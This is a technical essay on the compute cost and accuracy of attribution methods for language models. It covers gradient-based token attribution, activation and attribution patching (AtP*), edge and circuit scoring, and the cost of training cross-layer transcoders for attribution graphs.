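ReAGent replaces words with alternatives from a smaller language model and reruns the main model. Value Zeroing reruns the model with token representations set to zero.

Saliency took 2.0 times as long as attention weights on Llama and 2.5 times as long on Mistral, compared with the factor of two expected from the operation count. Integrated gradients used 16 times as many passes as saliency but took only 10 to 11 times as long, probably because Huang and Chan ran eight steps at once and short prompts leave a GPU partly idle. Value Zeroing on Llama took as long as 146 forward passes. The random baseline kept an average of 80 words per review, which suggests that reviews were about 160 words long and that Value Zeroing took the time of roughly one forward pass per word.

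The extra time didn't reliably improve fidelity. Integrated gradients scored below input-times-gradient on both models and took ten times as long. ReAGent did about as well as random scores. Value Zeroing had the best score on Llama in the table, but attention weights came close in less than a hundredth of the time and beat it on Mistral.

But the ranking depends on the test. In the reverse test, which adds tokens back in order of importance, input-times-gradient did better than attention weights on Llama and about as well on Mistral, while integrated gradients did worse than attention weights on both. Huang and Chan also found that an existing measure, which keeps each token with a probability equal to its score, favors methods with higher average scores because they keep more of the text. On film reviews, random scoring got 0.132 on this measure and saliency only 0.087, because random scoring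 kept 80 words and saliency kept 21. After Huang and Chan made every method keep the same share of the text, most beat random scoring only when that share was above half.

Published timings for models above 30 billion parameters are hard to find. Huang and Chan tested Llama 3.1 70B, compressed to four bits, but reported only the fidelity of the attributions. Integrated gradients scored lowest, at 0.366, on a measure of how much the output changes when important tokens are removed. Random scores got 0.377 and attention weights got 0.416. Based on the operation count, saliency on a 1,000-token prompt would take about 0.1 seconds on eight GPUs that each sustain 400 trillion operations per second, and integrated gradients with 20 steps would take about 2 seconds. Real software would probably be several times slower.

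### One backward pass for every generated token

Finding out which prompt tokens influenced each token of an answer requires a separate backward pass for each generated token. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) takes this approach, scoring all the earlier tokens for each generated token and then averaging the scores over pairs of sentences.

One forward pass is enough for all the targets if the software keeps the activations, but each target needs its own backward pass through all the text before it. The table gives times for Llama 3.1 70B with a 1,000-token prompt on the same eight GPUs. These times exclude the extra computation that attention needs on long texts.

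| Answer length | One target per token | One target for the whole answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 4.6 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| 1,000 tokens | 66 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| 10,000 tokens | 44 minutes | 1 second |

Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before they answer. For long answers, the values in the middle column grow with the square of the length, and integrated gradients with 20 steps would increase the 44 minutes to about 15 hours. Methods that use second derivatives have the same problem. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) reports that its method's compute grows roughly linearly with the number of target tokens, from a higher starting point.

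Attributing many small targets can quickly add up to a lot of compute. Proietti and colleagues used language models' internal states to predict the brain scans of people reading a story, then attributed the prediction error to the words in the models' input. Most of their models had only 1 to 2 billion parameters, but input-times-gradient took about 1,890 hours on an H100 GPU, integrated gradients 1,148 hours and SmoothGrad 1,301 hours.

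These totals can't be used to rank the methods, because they cover different sets of runs. Even for Gemma 2B on the same book chapter, input-times-gradient took 208 hours and integrated gradients took less than four, although integrated gradients needs 20 times as many passes. Those two runs must have differed in something besides the method.

For the same chapter, input-times-gradient on Llama 3.2 1B took 38 hours to attribute the brain predictions and 23 minutes to attribute the next-word predictions. The chapter covers about 1,300 scans. Brain prediction has 24 targets per scan (eight readers times three layers), and each target depends on 16 words, each with its own 640-word context. That makes about half a million contexts, at 0.28 seconds each. Next-word prediction has only one target per scan.

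### One target for the whole answer

The simplest way to avoid repeated passes is to add the targets together. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) uses the log probability of the whole output, which is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so one backward pass gives each prompt token's total effect.

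The total no longer shows which part of the answer a prompt token affected. If the token raises the log probability of one answer token by 2 and lowers that of another by 2, its total is zero.

Choosing only the final answer as the target can understate the contribution of input that the model used earlier in its reasoning. Suppose a model reads a contract, writes in its reasoning that the notice period is 30 days, and then answers "30 days". The answer depends directly on the sentence in the reasoning, so that sentence gets most of the credit and the contract gets little. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) therefore counts both the input's direct contributions and those that pass through intermediate tokens.

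FlashTrace, introduced in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (2026), handles a span of output tokens together, then traces importance back through the reasoning. It ran over 130 times as fast as existing methods, and a single round of tracing back improved its fidelity.

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the whole response, including the reasoning, as one target. The method runs the model on the original prompt and again with the tokens under study replaced by an end-of-text marker, keeping the response fixed. One backward pass then divides the change in the response's log probability among those tokens.

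This backward pass replaces each derivative with the average slope between the two runs. For the product xy, moving from (0, 0) to (2, 5), it multiplies the change in x by the mean of y, so x gets 2 × 2.5 = 5. In the same way, y gets 5 × 1 = 5. Integrated gradients gives the same scores here but needs many more passes. In a deep network the two methods can differ, but the DeltaTrace scores still add up to the measured change.

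On 16 examples with Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace took 11.4 seconds in total and used at most 18.8 GB of memory, while FlashTrace took 12.2 seconds and used at most 21.5 GB. Liang and colleagues also compared the fidelity of seven methods on 13 tasks by masking the highest-scoring tokens and measuring how quickly the response's log probability fell. DeltaTrace did best on 10 of the tasks. On mathematics problems it scored 0.232, where lower is better, compared with 0.349 for FlashTrace, 0.368 for relevance propagation and 0.380 for a perturbation method.

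The masking test uses the same end-of-text marker as DeltaTrace's reference run, which probably favours DeltaTrace. A separate test measured how much of the annotated evidence each method ranked near the top. On tasks that require following a chain of variable assignments, DeltaTrace recovered 88% of the evidence, relevance propagation 79%, FlashTrace 77% and the perturbation method 30%. FlashTrace still had a better masking score than DeltaTrace on questions that required eight separate items.

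### Reusing attention during generation

Kang and colleagues' system, vStream, shows which parts of an image a model relies on while the model is still reasoning, without computing gradients at run time. A separate vision model first divides the image into 16 to 128 regions, such as objects or blocks of text. For each reasoning step and region, vStream records the average attention in every head of every layer, then combines these averages using one learned weight per head.

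To learn the weights, Kang and colleagues hid random sets of regions and measured how much the log probability of the model's text fell. They used 32 random sets for each of 2,000 examples, which took about 4.5 hours on one GPU. During use, a background process scores each finished reasoning step while the model writes the next one.

The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-8B. Rank agreement compares each method's ranking of regions with the regions' measured effects. The last column gives the fall in log probability after hiding the five top-ranked regions.

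| Method | Seconds per 10 tokens | Rank agreement | Effect of top five regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.010 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| Average attention | 0.020 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Input gradient | 2.80 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Relevance propagation | 2.60 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| vStream | 0.024 | 0.72 | 1.00 |

Learning a weight for each attention head nearly doubled the rank agreement of plain attention and added almost no time. Averaged over all models, vStream had a rank agreement of 0.70 and took 2.1 milliseconds per token, while removing parts of the image and rerunning the model had a rank agreement of 0.72 and took 150 milliseconds. However, vStream's predictions explain only about 65% of the variance in the measured effects, so individual scores can be far off.

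The speedup of up to 117 times over the input gradient depends on computing a gradient for every token. Kang and colleagues' operation count allows one backward pass for a combined target, such as all the tokens in a reasoning step. If a step has 50 tokens and a pass takes 0.28 seconds, one gradient per step would take 0.056 seconds per ten tokens, only about twice as long as vStream. It would still need memory for activations and would compete with generation for the GPU.

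Kang and colleagues argue that their method would be as efficient on a 70-billion-parameter model, but they tested none above 9 billion. The arithmetic supports them. Llama 3.1 70B has 5,120 attention heads, so scoring 50 regions for 2,000 tokens takes about half a billion multiplications, a negligible share of a forward pass. Getting the attention weights is harder. Fused attention doesn't return them, so Kang and colleagues use ordinary attention in the layers that connect text to the image. *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, a 2025 paper by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, uses attention in a similar way to attribute outputs to text. There, a long prompt would make the attention tables much larger.

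Each model needs its own weights, and weights learned on one kind of task work less well on others. Rank agreement on documents was 0.54 when the weights were trained on mathematics problems alone and 0.74 when they were trained on a mixture of tasks. Kang and colleagues also trained only on examples that the model answered correctly. When the model went on to give a wrong answer, the accuracy of vStream's predictions began to fall about a fifth of the way through the reasoning. They suggest using that drop as an early warning, but measuring it requires computing the exact effects, which vStream was built to avoid.

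## Attributing an output to model components

Scores for input tokens show which parts of a prompt influenced an answer, but not which parts of the model used them. Activation patching measures each component's effect exactly by replacing one component's output at a time and rerunning the model. A gradient can estimate the effects of all components at once.

### One forward pass per component

Activation patching uses two prompts that lead to different answers. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, use one prompt that names the city of Barcelona and asks for its country, and another that names Beijing. The researcher runs both prompts, then runs the Barcelona prompt again with one component's output replaced by its output from the Beijing run. If "Spain" becomes much less likely, the component was carrying information about the city. The effect of the component is

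effect = loss with the replacement − loss without it,

where the loss is minus the log probability of "Spain".

The number of forward passes depends on what counts as a component. The table gives the totals for Llama 3.1 70B on a 1,000-token prompt, using eight GPUs that each sustain 400 trillion operations per second.

| Components | Forward passes | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Each head and MLP, at all positions together | 5,200 | 4 minutes |
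| Each head, at each position | 5.1 million | 2.6 days |
| Each MLP neuron, at each position | 2.3 billion | 3.2 years |

Testing every neuron at every position would take about 5% of the compute Meta used to train the model, and the result would explain one output on one prompt. Kramár and colleagues count a similar number of neuron-position pairs, 2.7 billion, for Chinchilla, an earlier 70-billion-parameter model, at 1,024 tokens. Averaging over many pairs of prompts multiplies the compute by the number of prompt pairs.

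A program can avoid some of this work by caching results. A change at layer 40 and position 500 cannot affect earlier layers or positions, so reusing their cached results skips about three quarters of the computation on average. The computation for the neurons would still take most of a year.

The total compute for testing every neuron at every position also grows quickly with model size. A model with depth L and width d has a number of neurons proportional to Ld, and each forward pass takes compute proportional to Ld². Doubling the width therefore multiplies the total by eight, and doubling the depth multiplies it by four. Doubling the prompt length also multiplies it by four, because there are twice as many positions to test and each pass takes twice as long.

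### A first-order estimate for every component

Attribution patching, which the researcher Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, replaces the reruns with a gradient. Write a for a component's output on the clean prompt (Barcelona) and b for its output on the other prompt. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to that output on the clean prompt, the first-order Taylor approximation is

loss at b ≈ loss at a + (b − a) · g.

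Subtracting the loss at a leaves the estimated effect, (b − a) · g. For example, suppose a component outputs a = (1, 2) on the clean prompt and b = (3, 1) on the other, and the gradient g is (0.5, −1). The output changes by (2, −1), so the estimated effect is 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−1) = 2.

One forward pass on the clean prompt gives the value of a for every component, one forward pass on the other prompt gives b, and one backward pass on the clean prompt gives g. After that, each component needs only a short dot product. On Llama, the three passes take about 420 trillion operations for a 1,000-token prompt, or 0.13 seconds on the eight GPUs. The software also has to store the outputs from the other prompt, which take 4.6 GB for all the neurons.

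The estimate is exact if the rest of the model responds linearly to the component. Otherwise it can be badly wrong, so Kramár and colleagues recommend using it as a filter, ranking the components by estimated effect and then measuring the top ones by activation patching. Patching 1,000 components on Llama would take about 44 seconds. Patching exposes components with overestimated effects, but the main risk is a false negative, because patching only the top components can't recover an important one that the estimate ranked near the bottom.

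### The AtP\* test

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind carried out the first systematic study of attribution patching. They used four models from the open Pythia family, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They tested MLP neurons in one set of experiments and the query, key, value and output of each attention head in another. In both, they treated each of these as a separate component at each token position.

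The prompts included the Barcelona pair and a sentence in which Michael gives a drink to Jessica, where the model has to supply the second name. They also included a pair of unrelated text passages, 120 pairs of name prompts, and 100 pairs that test the choice between "a" and "an".

Attribution patching was compared with other methods by the total number of forward passes each needed to find and verify the components with the largest true effects. An ideal method would need one pass per component found. The other methods included testing components in random order, replacing random subsets together, and testing fixed blocks of components before searching inside the most important ones.

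Attribution patching needed less compute than all these alternatives. It was only somewhat less effective on the unrelated passages, which suggests that it doesn't depend on two carefully matched prompts. But it missed some important components, and Kramár and colleagues traced the misses to two causes. Their improved version, AtP\*, adds a correction for each.

### Saturated attention

Attention turns scores into weights with a softmax function, which is almost flat when one score is far above the others. Suppose a head gives two earlier tokens scores of 8 and 0. The first token then gets a weight of 0.9997, and suppose the head adds 10 times this weight to the logit for "Spain". Replacing the first token's key with the one from the other prompt lowers its score to −2. Its weight falls to 0.119, and the logit falls by 8.8.

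The derivative of a weight s with respect to its score is s(1 − s), which is only 0.00034 at a weight of 0.9997. For a score change of −10, the gradient therefore predicts a fall in the logit of 10 × 0.00034 × 10 = 0.034, about 260 times too small. The key would rank far below components with much weaker effects.

Overestimating an effect does less harm than underestimating it. If both scores start at 0, the weight is 0.5 and the gradient is at its largest. Lowering the first score by 10 reduces the logit by 5, but the gradient predicts a reduction of 25. The key would therefore rank too high, and verification would correct the error.

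AtP\* recomputes the softmax exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model. In the first example, replacing the key changes the two attention weights by −0.88 and +0.88. The logit's derivatives with respect to those weights are 10 and 0, so the new estimate is −8.8, which is correct.

Doing this for every query and key takes less than two extra forward passes. Calculating this directly for keys would take compute that grows with the cube of the prompt length, because each replaced key changes the attention weights for every later query. Kramár and colleagues reduce this to the square by computing only one new weight for each pair of tokens. This is enough because replacing a key changes that token's weight and rescales all the others by the same factor.

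The correction needs gradients with respect to the attention weights, so it can't use fused attention. Storing the full attention tables for all of Llama's layers would take about 26 GB at 1,000 tokens, but processing one layer at a time can avoid this.

### Cancelling effects

A component affects the output directly, by adding to the residual stream, and indirectly, through later layers that read what it added. Suppose its direct effect is +10 and its indirect effect is −9, for a total of 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, giving −9.9, the estimated total is 0.1, a tenth of the true value.

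The correction, GradDrop, runs a separate backward pass for each layer, with the gradient through that layer's contribution set to zero. It then averages the sizes of the estimates. If the indirect effect above passes through one later layer of an 80-layer model, dropping that layer gives an estimate of 10. Dropping the component's own layer gives 0, and dropping any one of the other 78 gives 0.1. GradDrop divides the sum, 17.8, by 79 to get 0.23.

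The corrected score of 0.23 is more than double the original, which moves the component up the ranking, but it is still well below the true effect. In this simple case, the correction also gets weaker as the number of layers grows, because the one pass that removes the cancellation has less weight in the average. With 160 layers, the score would be 0.16.

For a model with L layers, GradDrop needs L extra backward passes, or the equivalent of (L + 1)/2 if the software reuses intermediate results. With both corrections, AtP\* takes up to 85 passes on Llama, or about 3.7 seconds for 1,000 tokens on the eight GPUs. The number of passes and the compute per pass are both proportional to depth, so the total compute grows with the square of depth, while the compute for ordinary attribution patching grows linearly.

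### What the corrections gained

Both corrections reduced false negatives in Kramár and colleagues' tests. On the Barcelona prompt, recomputing the softmax produced most of the improvement for attention components in the 12-billion-parameter model. GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of three neurons that ordinary attribution patching had missed. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, which is strong evidence of cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so cancellation between direct and indirect effects can't explain why attribution patching missed it.

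GradDrop helped less when the researchers averaged over many pairs of prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the particular pair. It also adds extra backward passes even when there is no cancellation to correct. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend the full AtP\* for a single pair. For many pairs, they recommend only the softmax correction for attention components and ordinary attribution patching for neurons.

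Kramár and colleagues also propose a test for effects that remain hidden. The researcher sets aside the top-ranked components and replaces random subsets of the rest, many components at a time. For each component, the software compares the average effect of subsets that contain it with that of subsets that don't. A statistical test then gives an upper limit on the size of any missed effect at a chosen confidence level. The test assumes that effects are roughly additive. If pairs of components interact, each estimate has a bias equal to the component's total interaction with the others, multiplied by the proportion of components in a subset. They used proportions of 1% and 3%.

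The study tested whether AtP\* ranks components correctly, not whether its estimated effect sizes are accurate. AtP\* also did notably worse on the name prompts when Kramár and colleagues reversed the experiment, copying clean outputs into the other prompt to see whether they restored the answer. The researchers could not satisfactorily explain the drop.

### Edges and circuits

Researchers also score edges, the connections from one component's output to another's input, because scores for individual heads don't show whether one head uses another's output. Scoring an edge exactly means changing what the second component receives from the first without changing what the first sends to any other component. With Llama's heads and MLPs as components, there are about 17 million edges, and one pass for each would take more than eight days at 1,000 tokens per pass.

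Edge attribution patching scores them all from the same three passes. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, write the score as

(change in the upstream output) · (gradient at the downstream input).

The first factor depends only on the upstream component and the second only on the downstream one, so the software can compute each once and combine them in dot products. For Llama's 17 million edges over 1,000 positions, the dot products take about 270 trillion operations, roughly as many as two forward passes. Using the gradient removes the need for reruns, but the number of edges can still be a problem. With neurons as components, there would be about 2.6 trillion edges, and storing a two-byte score for each would take 5.2 TB.

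A variant called EAP-IG applies integrated gradients along a path between the two prompts. This helps when the gradient at the clean prompt is unrepresentative, as in the saturated example, but it needs more passes.

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), tests how well such scores identify the circuit behind a behaviour. It builds circuits of different sizes from the components or edges that a method scores highest, then measures how well they reproduce the full model's behaviour. The tasks include arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. Attribution methods and methods that learn which edges to remove did best at finding circuits.

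*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) names edge attribution patching and a version of EAP-IG as the benchmark's two best attribution methods. It also replaces the gradients in both with modified ones based on relevance propagation, which adds no passes, and finds that these work well for edges between heads and MLPs in Llama 3.1 models.

Learning which edges to remove takes repeated gradient steps for each task, so it needs many more passes than a single attribution. Edin and colleagues report that one such method, Uniform Gradient Sampling, scored 0.97 on the name task with GPT-2 and 0.98 with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, while random edges scored 0.25 and 0.28. Their table has no score for the method on that task with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma or the 8-billion-parameter Llama.

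*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports further gains from processing the scores, in a competition based on the benchmark. The most effective strategies for finding circuits were combining several methods and filtering out components whose contributions were unstable. Combining methods takes more compute than using one, because each method has to be run.

### When several tokens carry the same information

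Most of these studies judge accuracy against activation patching, but it too can give a misleadingly small effect. Suppose three tokens have attention scores of 5, 5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0. The head's output is 0.997. Setting the first score to 0 lowers the output by only 0.003, because softmax moves the weight to the second token, which has the same value. Setting both high scores to 0 lowers it by 0.33.

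Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. They prove that the gradient with respect to a score is

s_j × the sum over other tokens k of s_k(g_j − g_k),

where s is a token's attention weight and g is the derivative of the output with respect to that weight. When the tokens with large weights all have the same g, their differences are zero, and the remaining terms have tiny weights. In the example, the gradient for the first score is 0.0017. The gradient is correctly describing a small change to one score, but neither it nor a single replacement shows how much the output depends on the two tokens together.

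Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM) changes the backward pass to estimate the effect of changing several components together. It recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature, dividing the scores by a constant before converting them to weights. In the example, a temperature of 5 turns the scores into 1, 1 and 0. The third token's weight rises from 0.003 to 0.155, and the gradient for the first score rises about eightfold, to 0.013. GIM also treats the normalisation factor as a constant and halves the gradient to each factor of a product, as the R-lens does.

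GIM needs the same number of passes as edge attribution patching. Edin and colleagues report that it had the best results on the benchmark's circuit task, with models of up to 8 billion parameters. They also used it to score input tokens in seven models, the largest with 9 billion parameters, and it usually did better than other gradient methods. On one question-answering dataset, they measured how much a 1-billion-parameter Llama model's predictions shifted after they removed the highest-scoring tokens. The result was 0.18 for input-times-gradient, 0.38 with halved gradients alone, and 0.69 with all three changes.

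The temperature change is less well justified than the other two. Edin and colleagues chose it by experiment, and it sometimes made the scores less accurate on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. They also caution that it alters the backward pass in other ways, so the better results may not come entirely from correcting self-repair.

A GIM score and an activation-patching effect can thus differ and both be correct. Determining whether disabling one head would change an answer requires the individual effect. The joint effect is more useful for finding every place where the model stores a piece of information, because two redundant heads may each look unimportant alone.

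### One prompt and two passes

Attribution patching needs a second prompt that differs from the first in the right way, and for many real conversations there is no obvious choice. *Dual Path Attribution* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, ICML 2026) presents a method that needs no second prompt and takes one forward pass and one backward pass.

The backward pass starts with the target word's row of the unembedding matrix and propagates it back through the layers. At each layer, the resulting vector is the method's approximation of the direction in which a component's output would raise the target logit. A component's score is the dot product of its output with that vector.

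Where a layer multiplies several quantities, the method divides the credit between them. In an MLP, half goes through the gate and half through the vector that the gate multiplies. In attention, half goes through the values and a quarter each through the queries and keys. Jantsch and colleagues found that scoring individual components worked best with more weight on the gates, queries and keys, while scoring input tokens worked best with a more even split. They used the even split for both.

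*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the paper that renames the method, gives timings on an A100 GPU system. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on short factual statements and longer reading-comprehension passages.

| Method | Short prompts | Long prompts | Peak memory, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | 14.9 seconds | 5,371 seconds | 15.6 GB |
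| Dual Path Attribution | 5.0 seconds | 129 seconds | 17.5 GB |

The speedup is 3-fold on short prompts and 42-fold on long ones. Testing each of the model's 1,024 heads separately would require 1,024 forward passes per prompt, so these runs probably tested a smaller set, such as the input tokens. The speedup should be much larger for heads or neurons.

Jantsch and colleagues compared the method's scores for all 1,024 heads with those from exact activation patching on 200 name prompts. The correlation was 0.80, and the two methods shared 14 of their top 20 heads. The rank correlation was 0.905 among heads with a real effect but only 0.39 among all heads, because about 900 of them had almost no effect and their order was mostly noise. The 0.905 figure is more relevant for finding the important heads.

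They also set components to zero in order of importance, or kept only the most important ones, and measured the probability of the correct answer. Dual Path Attribution had a combined score of 123.5 on factual statements, compared with 81.4 for attribution patching. The scores were much closer on the name prompts, at 86.9 and 84.4. Ranking attention heads by the size of their activations scored 92.8 on factual statements and 92.9 on the name prompts, beating attribution patching on both tasks and Dual Path Attribution on the second.

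This comparison is somewhat unfair to attribution patching, which estimates the effect of replacing outputs with those from another prompt, not of setting them to zero. The good results from activation size also suggest that a method can do well on this test by keeping enough attention heads working, even if it hasn't found the specific ones responsible for the answer. The direct comparison with activation patching is better evidence.

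Dual Path Attribution explains the target word's logit, so it underestimates the contribution of heads that make the word more likely by lowering the logits of competing words.

### Whole layers and MLP blocks

Replacing a whole layer's output is a much larger change than replacing one neuron's, so a linear estimate is more likely to fail. Kramár and colleagues warned of this but tested only small components. In October 2026, Gu and colleagues measured the error for whole layers in SmolLM3-3B and OLMo3-7B as part of their work on LexFrame. LexFrame reads a state by running it through the remaining layers.

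One experiment used 64 text sequences. It removed everything that a layer, or its attention or MLP part, had added at one token position, and left the earlier positions unchanged. After completing the forward pass, it measured the change in the predicted token's logit relative to the average logit. It compared this change with a linear estimate, equivalent to attribution patching with zero as the replacement. It also tested the difference between two LexFrame readings, one with the component's contribution and one without.

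| Correlation with the measured effect, SmolLM3-3B and OLMo3-7B | Whole layer | Attention | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear estimate from the full model's gradient | 0.62 and 0.68 | 0.75 and 0.84 | 0.63 and 0.71 |
| Difference between LexFrame readings, order 1 | 0.88 and 0.90 | 0.79 and 0.85 | 0.88 and 0.90 |
| Difference between Jacobian lens readings | 0.12 and 0.15 | 0.18 and 0.20 | 0.10 and 0.12 |

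The linear estimate is nearly as good as the LexFrame difference for attention. Most of its disadvantage comes from the MLPs, where the later layers' response to removing the output is far from linear. The LexFrame difference does better even though it omits some of the attention between tokens, while the linear estimate uses gradients from the complete model. When Gu and colleagues used a linear estimate within LexFrame, the correlation for whole layers fell to 0.57 and 0.62, so the linear assumption must cause most of the error.

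Normalisation is one reason why the effects of large changes are hard to estimate from gradients. Suppose a state of (1, 0) becomes (0, 1), and the model then scales it to length 1. The correct result is (0, 1), but the ordinary gradient predicts (1, 1). Treating the scaling factor as a constant gives the right answer. If the state becomes (2, 0) instead, the ordinary gradient correctly predicts (1, 0), but holding the factor constant gives (2, 0). Kramár and colleagues' analysis of this simplified model suggests keeping the factor constant for large changes of direction but not for most small components.

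LexFrame is more accurate but takes more compute. Based on the number of passes it needs for its readings, comparing every layer of Llama with and without that layer's contribution would take about 120 forward passes, though this covers all token positions at once. The exact effect that Gu and colleagues measured could take only about 40 forward passes for 80 layers. Since the earlier positions don't change, the software could rerun the remaining layers for all positions together, using cached keys and values. With so few layers to test, there is little reason to accept the error of a linear estimate. Gradients are more useful for heads and neurons, which are more numerous and individually cause smaller changes.

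### Model size and approximation error

The published tests don't show the approximation error growing with model size, but they cover a limited range.

| Study | Largest model | What the test compared |
|---|---|---|
| Kramár and colleagues | Pythia, 12 billion | Rankings with exact patching |
| Edin and colleagues | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Behaviour of circuits with the full model |
| Jantsch and colleagues | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Head scores with exact patching |
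| Gu and colleagues | OLMo3, 7 billion | Layer scores with exact removal |

Jantsch and colleagues also tested input attribution on a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and found that the methods ranked in the same order, but in that test they masked tokens instead of measuring each component's effect.

Kramár and colleagues' study is the most useful for judging the effect of size, because its four models belong to one family. Attribution patching remained effective from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In Gu and colleagues' test, the linear estimate was more accurate for the larger model, but the two models differ in design and training as well as size, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of scale.

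Kramár and colleagues say that they cannot rule out different behaviour in the largest models. Nobody has checked every neuron in one of these models because exact patching would take too much compute, but checking every attention head would take less. Based on the operation count, testing each of Llama 3.1 70B's 5,120 heads on a 1,000-token prompt would take about four minutes on eight GPUs.

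## Attribution graphs and the models trained to produce them

Attribution patching can score thousands of neurons at once, but the scores don't show what a neuron represents or how neurons affect one another. An attribution graph is meant to show both for a single prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the likely next tokens and a set of learned features, each of which ideally responds to one recognisable concept. Each edge measures how much one node contributed to another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) built such graphs for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

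For the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", a graph of the small open model Gemma 2 2B shows "Dallas" activating features for Texas, which activate features that promote the word "Austin". The graph also shows a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) tested the path through Texas by suppressing the Texas features and activating features for California. The model's top answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento".

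Before producing attribution graphs for a model, a research group has to train a replacement for the model's MLPs once. Each graph then takes roughly one backward pass for every feature whose causes the researcher wants to trace.

### Transcoders

A single MLP neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes a graph of neurons hard to read. In 2024, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda used transcoders to address this problem. A transcoder is a wide network that learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, with only a few of the transcoder's features active at a time. Each feature has an encoder and a decoder, both vectors of d weights. The encoder determines how strongly the feature activates, and the feature adds its decoder to the output in proportion to that activation.

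The features of a cross-layer transcoder also write to later layers. If a_k holds the feature activations at layer k, the transcoder approximates the MLP output at layer ℓ as

D_1→ℓ a_1 + D_2→ℓ a_2 + … + D_ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ,

where D_k→ℓ is the matrix of decoders from layer k to layer ℓ. This makes graphs shorter. On an analogy about Copenhagen, per-layer transcoders gave Ameisen and colleagues a chain of seven steps made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version merged them into features at layer 1.

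### Why the parameters grow with the square of depth

Suppose each of L layers has F features. The encoders have LFd parameters in total. A feature at layer 1 needs L decoders, one at layer 2 needs L − 1, and one at the last layer needs a single decoder, which adds up to L(L + 1)/2 decoders for each set of L features. The total is

LFd + FdL(L + 1)/2 = FdL(L + 3)/2.

Per-layer transcoders have only 2LFd parameters. With 80 layers and the same number of features, the cross-layer version is about 21 times as large.

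F is often 32 times the model's width or more. At 32 times, the transcoder has 4(L + 3)/3 times as many parameters as the model's own layers, which have 12Ld². For an 80-layer model, that is about 110 times as many.

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers and a width of 2,304, so two million features give 67 billion parameters. Training these on a billion tokens takes 4.0 × 10²⁰ operations. Ameisen and colleagues estimate 3.8 × 10²⁰. The table includes their two estimates, one actual training run, and an extrapolation to Llama 3.1 70B.

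| Model | Features | Training tokens | Operations | H100 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, actual run | 1 million | 0.3 billion | 3.7 × 10¹⁹ | 136 |
| Gemma 2 2B, estimate | 2 million | 1 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 210 |
| Gemma 2 9B, estimate | 5 million | 3 billion | 6.9 × 10²¹ | 3,844 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, extrapolation | 30 million | 16 billion | 9.8 × 10²³ | 550,000 |

The estimates assume that GPUs run at half their peak speed. For Llama 3.1 70B, I used the feature and token counts of Anthropic's largest transcoder for Haiku. The resulting transcoder would have 10 trillion parameters, and training it would take about 15% of the compute Meta used to train Llama itself. Nobody has published how many features a model of this size needs, so the figure could be much too high or much too low.

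Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) report the actual run in *CLT-Forge*, a paper on an open-source training library. The run took 17 hours on eight GPUs, or 136 GPU-hours. At half of peak speed, the operation count would give about 21 GPU-hours.

### Reducing the training cost

Most of the operations in these counts multiply decoders by zero, because only a few hundred of the millions of features are active at each token. Ameisen and colleagues calculate that skipping the zeros could cut the operations by a factor of up to L/2, or 40 for Llama 3.1 70B, but they didn't implement this. Draye and colleagues implemented it for the decoding step. When few enough features are active, their software looks up only those features' decoders and adds them together. If the number of features is 32 times the model's width, the lookup is faster below about 100 active features.

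Storage is another obstacle, because training needs the input and output of every MLP. For a model with L layers of width d, these take up 4Ld bytes per token at 16-bit precision. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a billion tokens would require over 130 TB for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The formula gives about 42,000 TB for Llama 3.1 70B and 16 billion tokens. Draye and colleagues reduced one set of stored activations from about 20 TB to 4 TB with 8-bit numbers and compression, though the 8-bit numbers introduced an error of 12.5%.

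Another solution is to compute activations during training and keep only a small buffer of them, but this limits how thoroughly the software can shuffle the tokens. Ameisen and colleagues found that training without shuffling gave significantly worse results, whereas Lindsey and colleagues found little effect on the final transcoder.

Per-layer transcoders avoid the quadratic growth. With the same 30 million features, they would take about 26,000 GPU-hours for Llama 3.1 70B. But they need more features to reach the same quality, and Ameisen and colleagues found that cross-layer transcoders did at least as well for the same training compute. Lindsey and colleagues also tried sharing decoders, so that all features writing to a given layer use the same one. On GPT-2, this matched a cross-layer transcoder with the same number of parameters only when they added a direct linear connection from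 input to output.

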